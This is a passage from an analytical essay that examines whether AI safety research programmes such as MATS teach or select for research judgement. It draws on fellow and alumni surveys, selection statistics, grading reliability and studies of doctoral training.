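| Developing a theory of change | No change | A substantially more developed model | 5.9 |

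(MATS gives the second average as 7.0 in its summary and 6.9 in the detailed results.)

The answers to the three questions are not directly comparable. For the first, fellows had to compare MATS with the summer they would otherwise have had, whereas the other two covered only change during the programme. This complicates the apparent finding that fellows improved about as much at steering their research as at the technical work, which would be surprising if programmes teach methods and neglect judgement.

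That matters because many fellows would have learned technical skills anyway. When asked what they might have done without MATS, 46% mentioned independent study, 50% independent research and 41% working at a technology company. Suppose a fellow's technical skill improves by eight points during MATS but would have improved by three without it. The first scale measures only the difference, so the rating is five. The fellow's ability to steer a project improves by five points and would have improved by two anyway. The second scale measures the whole improvement, so that rating is also five, although MATS added only three points.

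Fellows also interpreted the questions in overlapping ways. One fellow, explaining an improvement in technical skills, mentioned having a better idea of what questions to ask and what standards of proof to apply, which are parts of research judgement. Another, explaining an improvement at steering research, mostly described being more confident in stating hypotheses, which doesn't necessarily mean the hypotheses were better. Fellows were also very happy with the programme, rating their likelihood of recommending it at 8.9 out of 10, and this may have raised all of their ratings.

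For winter 2023–24, MATS had fellows rate their abilities on the same scales before and after the programme. This gives a fairer comparison:

| Ability | Average change on a 10-point scale |
|---|---|
| Breadth of knowledge about the field | +1.93 |
| Technical skill | +1.53 |
| Research taste | +1.35 |
| Theory of change | +1.25 |

Technical skill was still only slightly ahead of taste, so the mismatched questions may not have been the main reason for the small gap in summer. On the taste scale, a score of 5 described someone who can tell when they are stuck but may not find a direction that works, and an 8 described someone who can typically find and pursue good directions independently. A fellow who started at 5 and made average progress would therefore get a little less than halfway to 8.

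There are still two reasons for caution. The change includes whatever the fellows would have learned that winter without MATS, and 24% said they would most likely have been doing alignment research without a mentor. People's standards may also shift as they learn. A newcomer who improves during ten weeks with an excellent researcher may also realise how poor their judgement was, and so give themselves the same score as before. Enthusiasm could have the opposite effect and exaggerate progress. As at Refine, participants were rating the same ability they needed in order to rate themselves accurately. Mentors' scores have other problems, which the next section covers.

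### What fellows valued and what still stood in their way

Mentors were important to most fellows, but so were peers. In summer 2023, 61% of fellows said at least half the value of MATS came from their mentor. In winter, 38% named mentoring as the most valuable part of the programme, and half of the others named their peers.

Peers may help with judgement as well as company. One summer fellow described people talking about their research all day, with quick comments on which approaches would work and which seemed unimportant, and guessed that this had tripled the speed at which they improved their ideas. Fellows can have these conversations many times a day, whereas a mentor is usually available once or twice a week. Peers know less than the mentor but are easier to disagree with, which is why Wentworth preferred them for exercises in self-criticism.

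MATS also asked winter fellows about the obstacles to a successful career in AI safety. By the end of the programme, fewer of them mentioned a lack of mentoring, collaborators, experience with a particular agenda or skill in writing grant proposals. The most common obstacle was their publication record, which more than 60% mentioned. Funding came second, and fellows mentioned it more often at the end of the programme than at the start. This did not surprise MATS, since fellows had just received a grant when they answered the first survey and had to find new funding by the second.

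One fellow wrote in "research taste" under "other". MATS seems not to have offered it as an option, so its absence from the main results does not mean that fellows thought their judgement was good enough. Fellows can also notice a lack of publications more easily than a tendency to choose weak questions, and they have reason to care about publications because employers and funders will look at them.

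The extension gives them time to work on it. After summer 2023, MATS expected fellows to spend the extension turning their projects into what was usually their first publication. *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* covers the 36 fellows who continued for four months after the winter programme. Based on a survey at the end and further surveys and interviews about five months later, it reports that 75% had published results as a paper, a forum post or code. That is an achievement after about half a year of research, but a fellow can finish the project that a mentor suggested in January without ever choosing another question. MATS now offers longer extensions, which leave more time for a second project. It would be useful to know how many fellows start one, and who chooses it.

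### What alumni credit MATS with

In the third quarter of 2025, MATS asked alumni how the programme had helped them, and 123 replied. *Where do MATS alumni go?* reports how many named each kind of help.

| How MATS helped | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Increased research or technical skill | 32 |
| Stronger résumé | 30 |
| Professional connections | 24 |
| Reference from the mentor | 21 |
| One-to-one support from MATS staff | 13 |
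| Other | 6 |

Skill has the most mentions of any category in the table, yet the accompanying text concludes that connections and résumés dominate and that alumni name skill less often. That conclusion holds only if connections, résumés and references count as one category, with 75 of the 126 mentions (60%). Grouping them is defensible, since all three help a person get a job or a grant. But the survey gave alumni three ways to credit career prospects and only one to credit learning, which alone could make career benefits look more common.

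The skill option is also too broad to show whether MATS teaches judgement. An alumnus who learned to train probes and one who learned which probes are worth training would both choose "research or technical skill". Anywhere from none to all of the 32 who chose it could have had judgement in mind, which is at most 26% of the people who replied. Some of the others may also have improved their judgement but considered a reference or a new contact more important.

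Many alumni also valued the credential, although MATS told applicants in January 2026 that they might want to reconsider if they were mainly looking for an academic credential or a résumé signal. The credential can still benefit fellows who came to learn, and it may even help them become independent if it gets them a job where they can choose their own questions. But it would have this benefit even if the programme taught them nothing, as long as employers trusted MATS to admit good people.

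The survey was voluntary, and *Where do MATS alumni go?* warns that successful alumni who are still in touch with MATS were more likely to answer. Of the 106 respondents the analysis could match to a cohort, 33 came from the eighth, which by MATS's numbering took place in summer 2025. They answered during the programme or within weeks of its end, when they could already have a reference and new contacts but had little time to test their judgement without a mentor.

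It is also hard to credit one programme with someone's later independence. Kidd lists Apollo Research first among the organisations that MATS alumni have founded, and AI Safety Camp counts two of Apollo's founders among its own alumni. Founders who attend several programmes may have learned something from each, or they might have founded an organisation anyway. *MATS fellow selection* (2026) combines the alumni survey with application data, mentor evaluations and publication records from several cohorts, mainly to improve how MATS chooses its fellows.

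## Can programmes select for judgement or measure it?

If ten weeks is too short to teach much research judgement, a programme could instead admit people who already have some, as Shimi's post-Refine list of selection traits implied. It would then have to recognise judgement in strangers. It would also have to measure judgement to find out whether its fellows improve, because fellows would be using that same judgement to rate themselves.

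The most detailed evidence on both problems is *MATS fellow selection*, a collection of 31 analyses dated 10 May 2026. It is unsigned and hosted outside MATS's website, and MATS does not appear to have acknowledged it publicly, but its description of the selection process fits what MATS has published. Both the collection and MATS's *Summer 2026* page list 120 fellows and 100 mentors. The collection counts about 120 offers from 2,200 applications, or 5.5%, which is within the range of about 4–7% that MATS gives applicants. For winter 2027, MATS lists central assessments of "research taste and technical implementation skills", after which mentors rank the applicants they want.

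The statistics are harder to check because outsiders don't have the data. The text contradicts the tables beside it in several places, and it says the summer programme had just started when it was still weeks from beginning in June. Mentions of a "project memory" suggest that part of the text was produced with an AI coding assistant. The numbers may still be right, but it is safer to rely on the tables than on the conclusions next to them.

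### How MATS chose its summer 2026 fellows

A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short, then graded the rest against written criteria. Applicants for empirical research got a general score:

general score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical skills + 0.15 × soft skills

Machine learning engineering made up half of the technical mark, software engineering 30% and mathematics 20%. The research mark also depended on how close an applicant's experience was to the streams they wanted. Applicants with closely related experience kept the full mark, those from neighbouring fields kept 85% of it and those from distant fields kept 60%. This makes sense for filling places on particular projects, but it counts against the kind of outsider Shimi had hoped to attract.

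Roughly the top 600 could then apply to streams, and mentors ranked the applicants they wanted. The part of the analysis titled *Did the 10.0 selection pipeline work?* counts an applicant as a success if at least one stream ranked them. A ranking is only a mentor's forecast, made before the applicant has done any work in the programme, and does not guarantee an offer.

Mentors also want different skills. Those in interpretability streams, which study the internals of models, favoured mathematics and research skills. Those in streams that study how to contain an AI that may be working against its developers favoured software engineering and soft skills. *Convergent & exploratory analyses* reports a median rank correlation of only about 0.20 between the general score and a stream's own ranking, on a scale where 1 means identical orderings, 0 means unrelated ones and −1 means opposite ones.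 For some streams, the correlation was negative.

### A test of research taste

Many of the empirical streams also tested applicants' research taste by asking them to assess a hypothetical research direction. *Does the research-taste work test predict rankings?* covers the 393 people with a final score.

| Result on the test | Applicants | Average score | Ranked by at least one stream |
|---|---|---|---|
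| Exceeds expectations | 55 | 64.4 | 47% |
| Meets expectations | 173 | 53.2 | 28% |
| Near expectations | 91 | 45.9 | 21% |
| Below expectations | 50 | 34.6 | 12% |
| Flagged for misusing AI | 24 | 64.2 | 12% |

The taste test had an AUC of 0.634 (95% confidence interval 0.570 to 0.694), so a randomly chosen ranked applicant would outscore a randomly chosen unranked one about 63% of the time. The general score did about as well on the same people, with an AUC of 0.624.

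The work test scores of applicants whom mentors ranked overlap a lot with those of the other applicants. *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* reports an average of 54.2 for ranked applicants and 50.4 for the others, and a quarter of the ranked applicants scored below 49.9. A programme that selected on this test alone would turn away many applicants its mentors wanted.

The taste score had a rank correlation of just 0.03 with the general score, so it could be measuring something the general score misses or mostly noise. Applicants who did well on one of the test's two parts tended to do well on the other, with a correlation of 0.64, so the test is at least measuring something consistently. However, both parts use the same scenario, and an applicant who misunderstood it would do badly on both. If the test does add information, the two scores together should predict rankings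 better than either alone. *Do additional Stage-2 signals add value over the composite?* reports that adding the taste score raised the AUC from 0.624 to 0.669, but the confidence interval for the gain runs from −0.005 to 0.095, so the true gain could be zero.

Mentors could probably see the results, since their streams had chosen to use the test. Some of the AUC may therefore reflect mentors' trust in the test. If mentors passed over people with low scores, the scores would predict rankings even if they were unrelated to judgement. Only the later work of the people who took the test could show whether it measures judgement, and no such work existed in May.

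The last row of the table is the most worrying for anyone who wants to test judgement remotely. MATS bans language models from applications unless a test explicitly permits them, and the 24 people it flagged scored almost exactly as well as the top tier. Mentors ranked only three of them, apparently because they knew about the flag. The score did not distinguish applicants with good judgement from those who relied on a chatbot, and MATS can flag only those it detects. Some of the flagged applicants may also have been strong enough to score well on their own. The 0.634 includes the flagged applicants, who pull it down a little because they scored high but were rarely ranked, so the test probably worked slightly better among people who took it honestly.

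### Why a useful test can look useless

MATS has used a coding test for longer, so its scores can be compared with mentor evaluations. *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* covers the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. Coding scores predicted who got in, with AUCs of 0.71, 0.70 and 0.78. But among those admitted, the scores' rank correlations with mentor evaluations were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. The overview concludes that MATS should drop the test or give it less weight.

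That conclusion may be wrong because mentors evaluate only the people MATS admits. Suppose ten people apply, and imagine we could know how well each would do as a fellow:

| Applicant | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding test (10 = best) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Performance as a fellow (10 = best) | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 8 | 10 | 7 | 9 |

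Across all ten applicants, the rank correlation is 0.83. The programme admits the four with the best coding scores, G to J, and each of them would outperform everyone it rejects. But an evaluator who has data only on G to J finds a correlation of zero and might recommend scrapping the coding test.

Statisticians call this restriction of range. With more people, the correlation would usually shrink instead of vanishing. If *r* is the correlation among all applicants, and the coding scores of the admitted people are only *u* times as spread out as everyone's, a standard formula gives the correlation among the admitted:

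r′ = r·u / √(1 − r² + r²u²)

If admission halves the spread of coding scores, a correlation of 0.4 between those scores and mentor evaluations falls to about 0.21. This calculation assumes that the programme selects on coding scores alone, but MATS also considers other strengths. An applicant who codes badly needs another strength to get in, such as an excellent research record, which may also earn them a good mentor evaluation. This can lower the correlation further, even below zero.

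Each cohort had only 57 to 71 fellows, but pooling the three gives a correlation of about −0.09 between coding scores and mentor evaluations, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.23 to 0.06. So there is almost certainly no strong positive relation between the two among admitted fellows. Coding scores may still be useful for rejecting applicants who can't code well enough to do the work, so this evidence doesn't show that MATS was wrong to keep a three-to-five-hour coding test for its winter 2027 empirical applicants.

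The general score has the same problem. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI jointly run one of the streams and give some applicants a five-hour engineering task that they designed independently of MATS. *Does our composite predict an external work-test score?* finds a rank correlation of 0.05 (interval −0.17 to 0.26) between the general score and task results among the 87 people who completed it. All of them had already passed several rounds of selection, so the sample has what the analysis calls "severe range restriction".

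The general score predicts rankings with an AUC of 0.82 among everyone who applied for empirical research, but only 0.68 among those who passed the cut. The higher figure overstates the score's predictive power because mentors rarely considered anyone below the cut, while the lower one understates it because it excludes the weakest applicants. The taste test's correlation of 0.03 with the general score was also measured only among those who passed the cut, so the two might be more closely related among all applicants.

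### How far applications predict mentor evaluations

Besides coding scores, MATS has information on applicants' education and background. For the eighth and ninth cohorts, central reviewers also scored applicants on publication record, technical execution, motivation and research independence. *What application features predict mentor-eval scores?* combines this information into a formula for each cohort and reports how much of the variance in mentor evaluations the formula explains. The scale runs from 0%, which is no better than guessing the average for everybody, to 100%, which means predicting every fellow's evaluation exactly.

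The overview puts the share at about 25% at most, although its own figures are 8%, 34% and 26%. A summary page also gives different numbers of fellows for two of the cohorts. Even at 26%, the formula's typical error would be only about 14% smaller than the error from guessing the average every time.

These figures are probably too high, because a formula with many inputs will fit a small group partly by luck. The formulas seem to have used five inputs for the seventh cohort and nine for the others. If so, random numbers in place of the application data would have explained a surprising amount:

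| Cohort | Fellows | Variance explained | Expected from random data | After a standard correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seventh | 57 | 8% | 9% | About 0% |
| Eighth | 67 | 34% | 14% | 23% |
| Ninth | 55 | 26% | 17% | 12% |

The last two columns are rough because they depend on that count of inputs. The seventh cohort's applications apparently had no predictive value, and the later figures shrink by a third or more. The better results for the later cohorts probably come from the central reviewers' scores, which the seventh lacked. In the ninth cohort, those scores alone explained 18% of the variance among 59 fellows, according to *Do referee types predict mentor evaluations?*. Knowing whether an applicant had a reference from an AI safety organisation did not improve the prediction.

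Restriction of range works in the other direction. MATS only has evaluations of the people it accepted, and its predictions of performance might prove much more accurate if the people it rejected were evaluated too. Nobody can calculate the size of that effect from these figures.

American programmes that train people as both doctors and researchers, a larger field, have had the same difficulty. Using a national dataset, Brass, Tomaiuolo and colleagues (2025) found that no information from applications, alone or combined, predicted how well students did on the programme, how much research they did afterwards or where they worked. Publications during the doctorate, which were known for some students, did not predict a research-oriented workplace either. This study too had outcomes only for admitted students, but they included what people did years later, whereas the MATS evaluations come from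 the programme itself.

Programmes can get around weak applications by watching people do research. In winter 2023–24, Neel Nanda's applicants took a month-long remote course that ended in a research sprint, and MATS reports that the sprint informed his choice of fellows. He has kept a separate selection process. *Did the special-advance pathways add value?* reports that in the summer 2026 round, more than half of a small group he had trained got a ranking even though they had been rejected on the general score. Most of them got it through Nanda's own process, so this shows that his judgement differs from the general score, but not which is right. A month of work surely reveals more about a person's judgement than a form does, though it also trains applicants, and they have to be able to spare the time.

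### What mentors score

Mentors give each fellow four scores, for domain skill, research execution, knowledge of AI safety and commitment to the mission, and none for research judgement. A mentor might count judgement under execution or domain skill, but a fellow who carries out the mentor's idea superbly can score highly on all four.

The four scores are also correlated. *Are mentor evaluations measuring one thing or four?* tests this by finding the single number per fellow that best captures the differences in all four scores. That number would account for 25% of the variance if the scores were unrelated and equally spread out, and 100% if they were identical. It accounted for 62%, 60%, 66% and 69% in the sixth to ninth cohorts respectively, as we would expect if each pair of scores had a correlation of about 0.5 to 0.6.

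The analysis attributes this to a halo effect, in which a mentor's overall impression of a fellow influences every score. But people who are good at one part of research may also tend to be good at the others. The same mentor gives all four scores, so the data can't distinguish these explanations. Comparing two mentors' scores for the same fellow would help, since one mentor's overall impression would not influence the other's scores. Some fellows had more than one evaluation, but the analysis averages these first.

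Either way, adding a fifth score for judgement might not help much, because mentors would probably give high scores to the fellows they already rate highly. Mentors might separate judgement from their overall opinion of a fellow better if they answered factual questions, such as who proposed the main research question and whether the fellow ever argued for dropping it. MATS tells applicants that fellows who thrive tend to be willing to revise or abandon their initial ideas. This willingness is close to one of Shimi's four traits, but mentors don't score it.

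The scores also bunch together. *Has selection quality improved across cohorts?* reports an average between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 for every cohort, with about half the fellows in a cohort within two points of each other. It infers from the stable averages that changes to selection did not produce a visible jump in quality. That may be true, but mentors may also judge fellows against others they have worked with, in which case the average would stay near 7 even if the fellows got much better.

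### Grading research plans

The research plan comes closer to testing judgement, because it includes a theory of change and MATS has other people grade it. The grades also affect who gets an extension, which MATS now decides using mentors' endorsements and a double-blind review of work such as the plan.

If good plans and good mentor evaluations both reflected research ability, they should correlate. *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* finds rank correlations between them of 0.23, 0.11 and 0.06 in the seventh, eighth and ninth cohorts. The grades had almost no relation to whether fellows later published, with correlations of 0.08, −0.03 and 0.04.

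The analysis reports a steady decline in the first set of figures, with the weakest correlation in the ninth cohort, which had a more ambitious grading scheme. With 72 to 98 fellows per cohort, however, a drop from 0.23 to 0.06 could easily be chance. Pooling the cohorts gives a correlation of about 0.13, with an interval from roughly zero to 0.25. Small samples can therefore explain the apparent decline, but not the low overall correlation.

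Poor instruments could explain it. The reliability of a grade is the correlation between two graders who mark the same work independently. Random errors in grading weaken any relation between two measures:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

Suppose the quality of fellows' plans and the quality of their work have a true correlation of 0.5. If the plan grades have a reliability of 0.3 and the mentor evaluations 0.5, the correlation between the grades and the evaluations will be about 0.19. These reliabilities are invented, as the analysis reports none, but a study of similar judgements suggests that low values are realistic.

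In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated 135 research proposals. A language model wrote the proposals in answer to questions such as how to anticipate attacks that nobody has designed tests for. Four researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, spending about six minutes on each. When one researcher preferred one proposal to another, others agreed 53% of the time, barely better than chance.

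The researchers then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Discussion alone did not help, as overall agreement with people outside the pair was 49% afterwards. But agreement was 68% for judgements that researchers felt strongly confident about after the discussion, and 83% when those judgements also differed by at least two points, though the 83% figure is based on fewer than 20 comparisons.

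Baig and colleagues also recorded the discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement:

| Cause | Share of disagreements |
|---|---|
| Different expectations, such as how well a technique will generalise | 23% |
| Different views of importance, tractability and novelty, or how to weigh them | 21% |
| One researcher misread the proposal | 17% |
| One did not know about relevant earlier work | 9% |
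| Both found the text confusing | 6% |
| Unclear how far the proposal had to answer the question | 5% |
| Other | 19% |

Slower reading and graders who know the subject would resolve about a third of the disagreements. The two largest causes of disagreement are harder to remove, because competent people expect different things from a technique or care about different problems. If only one person grades a fellow's theory of change, the mark may depend on who that person is.

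Agreement about MATS plans is probably higher than 53%. The proposals in the experiment came from one system, which had already filtered out the weaker ones, so many may have been too similar in quality to tell apart. MATS's graders see plans by people of varying ability, and some of those plans will have obvious faults. Researchers in the experiment also sometimes judged work outside their area.

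The experiment also produced a set of 92 pairs of proposals for which the preferred one is relatively clear, with other researchers agreeing about 77% of the time. Baig and colleagues built the set to test AI models. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, chose the preferred proposal 60% of the time, and most others did no better than chance. A programme could give similar pairs to applicants, and a chatbot might help them less than it seems to have helped people on the MATS taste test, though this is a guess because the two tests involve different tasks. But the answers are only experts' preferences, so the worry about deference applies too.

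Both instruments may also work tolerably well but measure different qualities. Mentors don't score judgement, and they have good reason to care more about execution, since they can supply the judgement themselves. Arthur Conmy, who mentors an interpretability stream, values a good sense of the next step, but he says in his description of the stream that he finds it easier to steer a project than to teach someone to execute quickly from scratch. A fellow who makes an excellent argument for their project but runs experiments slowly would rightly get a high plan grade and a middling evaluation from such a mentor.

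The correlations with mentor evaluations are probably low both because the measures are poor and because they capture different qualities, and it is hard to separate these causes with the current data. MATS could start by having two people grade every plan independently. Close agreement between the graders would make the case for different qualities much stronger, but if they disagreed as often as the researchers in the experiment did, we could learn little about fellows from the low correlations.

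### No measure of later independence

The analysis tests selection and measurement using four outcomes: mentors' rankings, mentor evaluations, scores on the outside engineering task and publications. None measures whether people went on to choose and direct their own research.

Publications are the latest measure, but they don't show who chose the question, and a good new question may take years to produce a paper. Only 14% of fellows in the ninth cohort had published anything, after about six months at most, so its near-zero correlation between publications and plan grades means very little. The seventh cohort is a fairer test because at least 70% of its fellows had published, but the correlation was only 0.08.

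Applications seem to predict publications better than they predict mentor evaluations. *Do application features predict post-program publications?* reports AUCs of 0.72 to 0.78 for publications, but it tested its formulas on the same few dozen people used to build them, which inflates the AUCs. For the two latest cohorts, the strongest predictor was the reviewers' score for publications before the programme. A selector who relied on that score would favour people who had already learned to publish or had worked with someone who helped them publish.

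Correlations can also miss the few people who matter most, as Arb's count of new researchers can. After summer 2023, a member of MATS staff thought it plausible that the top one to five fellows account for most of a cohort's impact. A plan grade that always put the best five of 90 fellows at the top and ordered the other 85 at random would be extremely valuable to a funder, but its rank correlation with the true order would be only about 0.16. A grade that was slightly informative about everyone but very bad at finding the best five could have the same correlation.

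MATS once collected forecasts more closely related to later independence, when it asked mentors in winter 2023–24 what their fellows could achieve. Of the 56 fellows they evaluated, mentors thought 77% could write a first-author paper for a top conference, 41% could get a job offer from an AI lab's safety team and 16% (nine people) could found a new research organisation. Founding an organisation usually means choosing what to work on, though it does not require good judgement. More than two years have passed, so MATS could now compare what those nine fellows have done with what the other 47 have done.

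## What doctoral training shows about time and mentoring

Alignment programmes may produce few independent researchers because they are too short. A MATS fellow does about 400 hours of research before the extension, whereas a doctorate takes roughly three to seven years. If lack of time is the main problem, better exercises and selection won't help much, and newcomers should train for longer. Some people in the field recommend a doctorate for this reason. Education researchers have followed doctoral students for years and scored their work, which no alignment programme has done with its participants. Their results can therefore test parts of the explanation.

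### The case for a doctorate

Gleave (2024), in *More people getting into AI safety should do a PhD*, argues that a doctorate should be the default for people who want to become research leads. He expects research leads to have a direction of their own that junior researchers can work on, which is level four of independence, and thinks it typically takes about five years to reach that level.

His argument, like L Rudolf L's, depends mostly on mentors giving feedback much faster than experiments do. If a mentor judges one idea a week and experiments produce one result every six months, a student gets about 250 verdicts and ten results in five years of 50 working weeks. A fellow on a ten-week programme gets about ten verdicts and no results. Fellows could get more verdicts by bringing several ideas to each meeting, but they would need more time to get results.

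Gleave advises students to learn to predict the verdicts and reasoning of as many good researchers as they can, including other professors, senior students and postdocs (researchers in temporary posts after their doctorate). Eventually students will disagree with their supervisor, which he takes as a sign that they are becoming research leads. Learning to predict researchers in this way is much like building a shoulder advisor, except that the student can keep checking the predictions against the real person and sometimes against an experiment.

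He thinks the alternatives to a doctorate are usually worse. Self-employed researchers tend to lack a mentor, and he thinks most people need at least an hour of mentoring every other week. MATS offers at least twice that, though only for ten or twelve weeks. Engineers at a company learn to execute faster than doctoral students do, but their managers often set the agenda. A doctorate comes with three to five years of funding, which he considers long enough to try two or more ambitious agendas.

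Gleave concedes that a doctorate does very little to teach students whether a project matters for safety. A student might learn to predict whether a deception probe will work on new data without ever asking who needs one. Judging whether a project matters is a large part of what alignment programmes try to teach, so even an excellent doctorate would leave a gap. Gleave suggests filling it with safety conferences, workshops and internships. Students could also complete an alignment programme before starting a doctorate. In *You should consider applying to PhDs soon*, bilalchughtai (2024) encouraged recent MATS and ARENA participants to apply for doctorates if they had no immediate plans, since applying takes fairly little effort and keeps the option open.

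### Supervision, morale and urgency

One commenter on Gleave's post said that many doctorates teach bad methods of inference, reward obscure writing and sometimes give students an incentive to commit fraud. The commenter thought almost any other job would be better preparation than a doctorate under a bad supervisor. Gleave agreed that students should avoid such labs, but argued that even an ordinary doctorate trains people to compare results with a baseline, repeat runs and report confidence intervals. He often finds these missing from the work of people in AI safety who have had neither a doctorate nor close mentoring. These habits are mostly matters of method, though, so his reply does not show that an ordinary doctorate teaches judgement. Gleave also said that most students he had seen with flawed supervisors became fine researchers, but acknowledged that universities may have admitted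 people who would have done well anyway.

Another commenter thought people mostly avoid doctorates for personal reasons: the pay is poor, many students are miserable, and supervisors have little incentive to train them. Gleave, who enjoyed his own doctorate, replied that trying to create something new with little feedback is draining in any job. His impression was that mental health may be just as bad among self-employed researchers and at some alignment non-profits.

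People who have quit doctorates or watched others do them add more practical complaints. In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, an AI safety researcher who quit a German doctorate recalls regularly dropping ideas for experiments because they seemed to need more computing power than was available. This limits practice at levels two and three, since the student never finds out whether those ideas were any good. *How to PhD* warns that students can lose track of what is useful and finish with an understanding of the problem that is five years behind everyone else's.

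Gleave wrote that a doctorate looks unattractive if AI will transform society within five years, but much better if the change will take ten, because the researcher would still have about five years to contribute after finishing. A commenter objected that "within ten years" could mean next year. Another replied that research does not have to be useful in every possible future. If a doctorate made someone's research three times as good, they might do more good in half the time.

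Suppose that every year carries the same risk that AI makes further alignment research too late, and that after *H* years there is an even chance that this has happened. Somebody who spends *d* years training before they contribute anything can expect only 2^(−d/H) times as many useful working years. The training is therefore worthwhile if it multiplies the value of each later year by more than

2^(d/H)

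For a five-year doctorate, the required improvement is 1.4 times if *H* is ten years, 2 times if it is five, and 5.7 times if it is two. So people who agree about how much a doctorate teaches can disagree about whether to do one if they assume different values of *H*.

Two things could change those figures. As another commenter pointed out, doctoral students spend most of their time on research, so a student whose thesis is about alignment loses much less than five years. But people also improve in a job, so the doctorate has to teach them more than the job would have.

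### Guesses about the effect on research taste

In a June 2022 forum post, *What's the causal effect of a PhD?*, Gavin asked how much of this improvement a doctorate causes. People who lead alignment research very often have one. Doctorates may teach them research taste, but universities may also select people who already have it, and some employers require the degree. Gavin was doing a doctorate mainly in the hope of learning taste from hundreds of examples of good research decisions.

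| Who gave the estimate | Condition | Chance that a doctorate improves taste |
|---|---|---|
| Gavin | The supervisor has good taste and is available | 70% |
| Gavin | No condition on the supervisor | 20% |
| Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher | A new graduate goes to UC Berkeley, whether or not the supervisor meets Gavin's condition | About 95% |

Gavin's two figures imply that at most 29% of doctoral students have a supervisor with both taste and time (0.20/0.70). Shah thought less depended on the supervisor, because students also get feedback from each other and learn from how their own projects turn out. He was counting any improvement, however small, and warned that much of his confidence might come from the choice of Berkeley. Gavin agreed about Berkeley, but had been thinking of roughly the world's top 200 universities.

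Much of the gap between 20% and 95% therefore comes from the two men answering different questions. Gavin then suggested a stricter test of whether a doctorate improves taste more than four or more years of research alongside a full-time job. This is much closer to the counterfactual effect, but neither of them estimated it.

Gavin also proposed an experiment in which people undecided about an offer would let chance decide, but wasn't sure it would be ethical. Without such an experiment, individual cases can at least show that a doctorate is not necessary. Chris Olah, whom the 2022 career guide named as having set an influential agenda, does not even have an undergraduate degree, according to *AI safety researcher career review*.

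### What short courses add to a doctorate

Three studies in the general science journal PNAS provide better evidence than these guesses, although none compares people who did a doctorate with similar people who didn't. *Null effects of boot camps and short-format training for PhD students* (Feldon, Jeong and colleagues, 2017) examined short courses for new students. *Postdocs' lab engagement predicts trajectories of PhD students' skill development* (Feldon, Litson and colleagues, 2019) followed the same cohort for longer. *Mentorship and protégé success in STEM fields* (Ma, Mukherjee and Uzzi, 2020) covered whole careers.

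| Study | Sample | Comparison | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feldon and colleagues, 2017 | 294 doctoral students in the life sciences at 53 American institutions | 48 who attended a short course and 246 who did not | Research skills, publications and sense of belonging over two years |
| Feldon and colleagues, 2019 | 336 students from that cohort | Students whose lab members were more or less active | Twelve research skills, scored each year for four years |
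| Ma and colleagues | 37,157 mentors and students in biomedicine, chemistry, mathematics and physics, 1960–2017 | Students of future prizewinners and students of mentors with similar records | Prizes, election to the US National Academy of Sciences, and citations |

The short courses in the 2017 study lasted from two days to eight weeks, and students took them just before or just after their first year. Every student submitted a research report or proposal before starting the doctorate and another at the end of each year. Two biologists scored each submission without knowing who wrote it. Their criteria included whether the hypotheses were testable and whether the student had considered other explanations and the limits of the design.

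Feldon and colleagues made 115 comparisons between students who had taken a course and students who had not, and found no significant difference after correcting for the number of tests. Before the correction, two or four comparisons were significant, depending on which background factors they controlled for, and all favoured students who had not taken a course. If the comparisons were independent, chance alone would produce about six significant differences.

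Participants tend to be far more positive about such courses. In *Biosciences Proposal Bootcamp*, 76% of survey respondents said the boot camp had improved their research project or questions a moderate amount or a great deal. Feldon and colleagues point to earlier research in which people learned more from teaching spread over several months but felt they learned more from intensive teaching. The enthusiasm of AFFINE participants and MATS fellows may partly reflect the same illusion, but the study by Feldon and colleagues cannot show this because it did not measure its own participants' satisfaction.

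Word (2017), in *When Do Workshops Work?*, replied on behalf of the Carpentries, which teaches two-day coding and data workshops and so has an interest in whether short courses work. She accepted that spaced teaching is better but said short courses are often the only practical option. She objected that the study lumps together courses with different aims, and that students' later doctoral training may have covered the same material and hidden any benefit.

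The first objection is strong. Only 22 of the 48 participants reported training in experimental design. If that training raised their scores in the skill by 0.4 standard deviations, the average for all 48 would rise by only 0.18, and a comparison of 48 students with 246 would detect a difference that small about one time in five. So the study is good evidence against a large, lasting benefit from short courses in general, but weak evidence against a modest benefit in one skill.

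How far the study applies to alignment depends on the programme. BlueDot's 30-hour course and ARENA's five weeks fall within the range of lengths studied, and ARENA teaches techniques, as most of the courses in the study did. MATS is longer than any of those courses, even without its extension, and its fellows spend the time on research with a mentor. The students in the study also had years of supervised research ahead, so those who missed the course could catch up. Many alignment newcomers don't, so a short course might make more difference to them, or its effects might fade because they get no practice.

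Feldon and colleagues also suggest that the courses may teach skills in the wrong order. In earlier studies, doctoral students did not improve much at experimental design or data analysis until they could use the existing literature and form testable hypotheses. This supports Shimi's view that Refine should have started with a detailed understanding of the problem. It also gives newcomers reason to question whether a coding bootcamp is the best first step, though the evidence comes from biology and alignment has a much smaller literature to learn.

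Longer programmes seem to improve some outcomes. *How Does the Duration of an Undergraduate Research Training Program Impact the Development of Professional Research Skills* compares a two-year programme with a one-year version. Students on the longer one had higher ratings for research skills and more publications, but were no more likely to go on to graduate study or see themselves as researchers. A second year also gives students more time to finish a paper, so the higher publication count is weak evidence of better judgement.

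### Who helps students improve

Four years in a lab clearly did not guarantee better scores in the 2019 study. Of the doctoral students, 35% improved steadily, 13% got worse and then better, and 51.5% stayed level or declined slightly. (The paper gives the first group as 75 students, but 35% would be 105, so the 75 may be a misprint. Either way, more than half stayed level or declined.) Some of the decline may come from the measurement, because students could submit a draft paper one year and a thesis proposal the next, and a proposal has no results for them to interpret.

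Feldon and colleagues then used students' second-year descriptions of activities in the lab to check whose activities predicted the students' progress. They counted a student as making good progress between two years if the student moved into a higher-scoring group or stayed in the highest.

| Activity in the lab | What it predicted | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Postdocs took part in discussions | Steady improvement over four years | 4.2 (1.6 to 11.1) |
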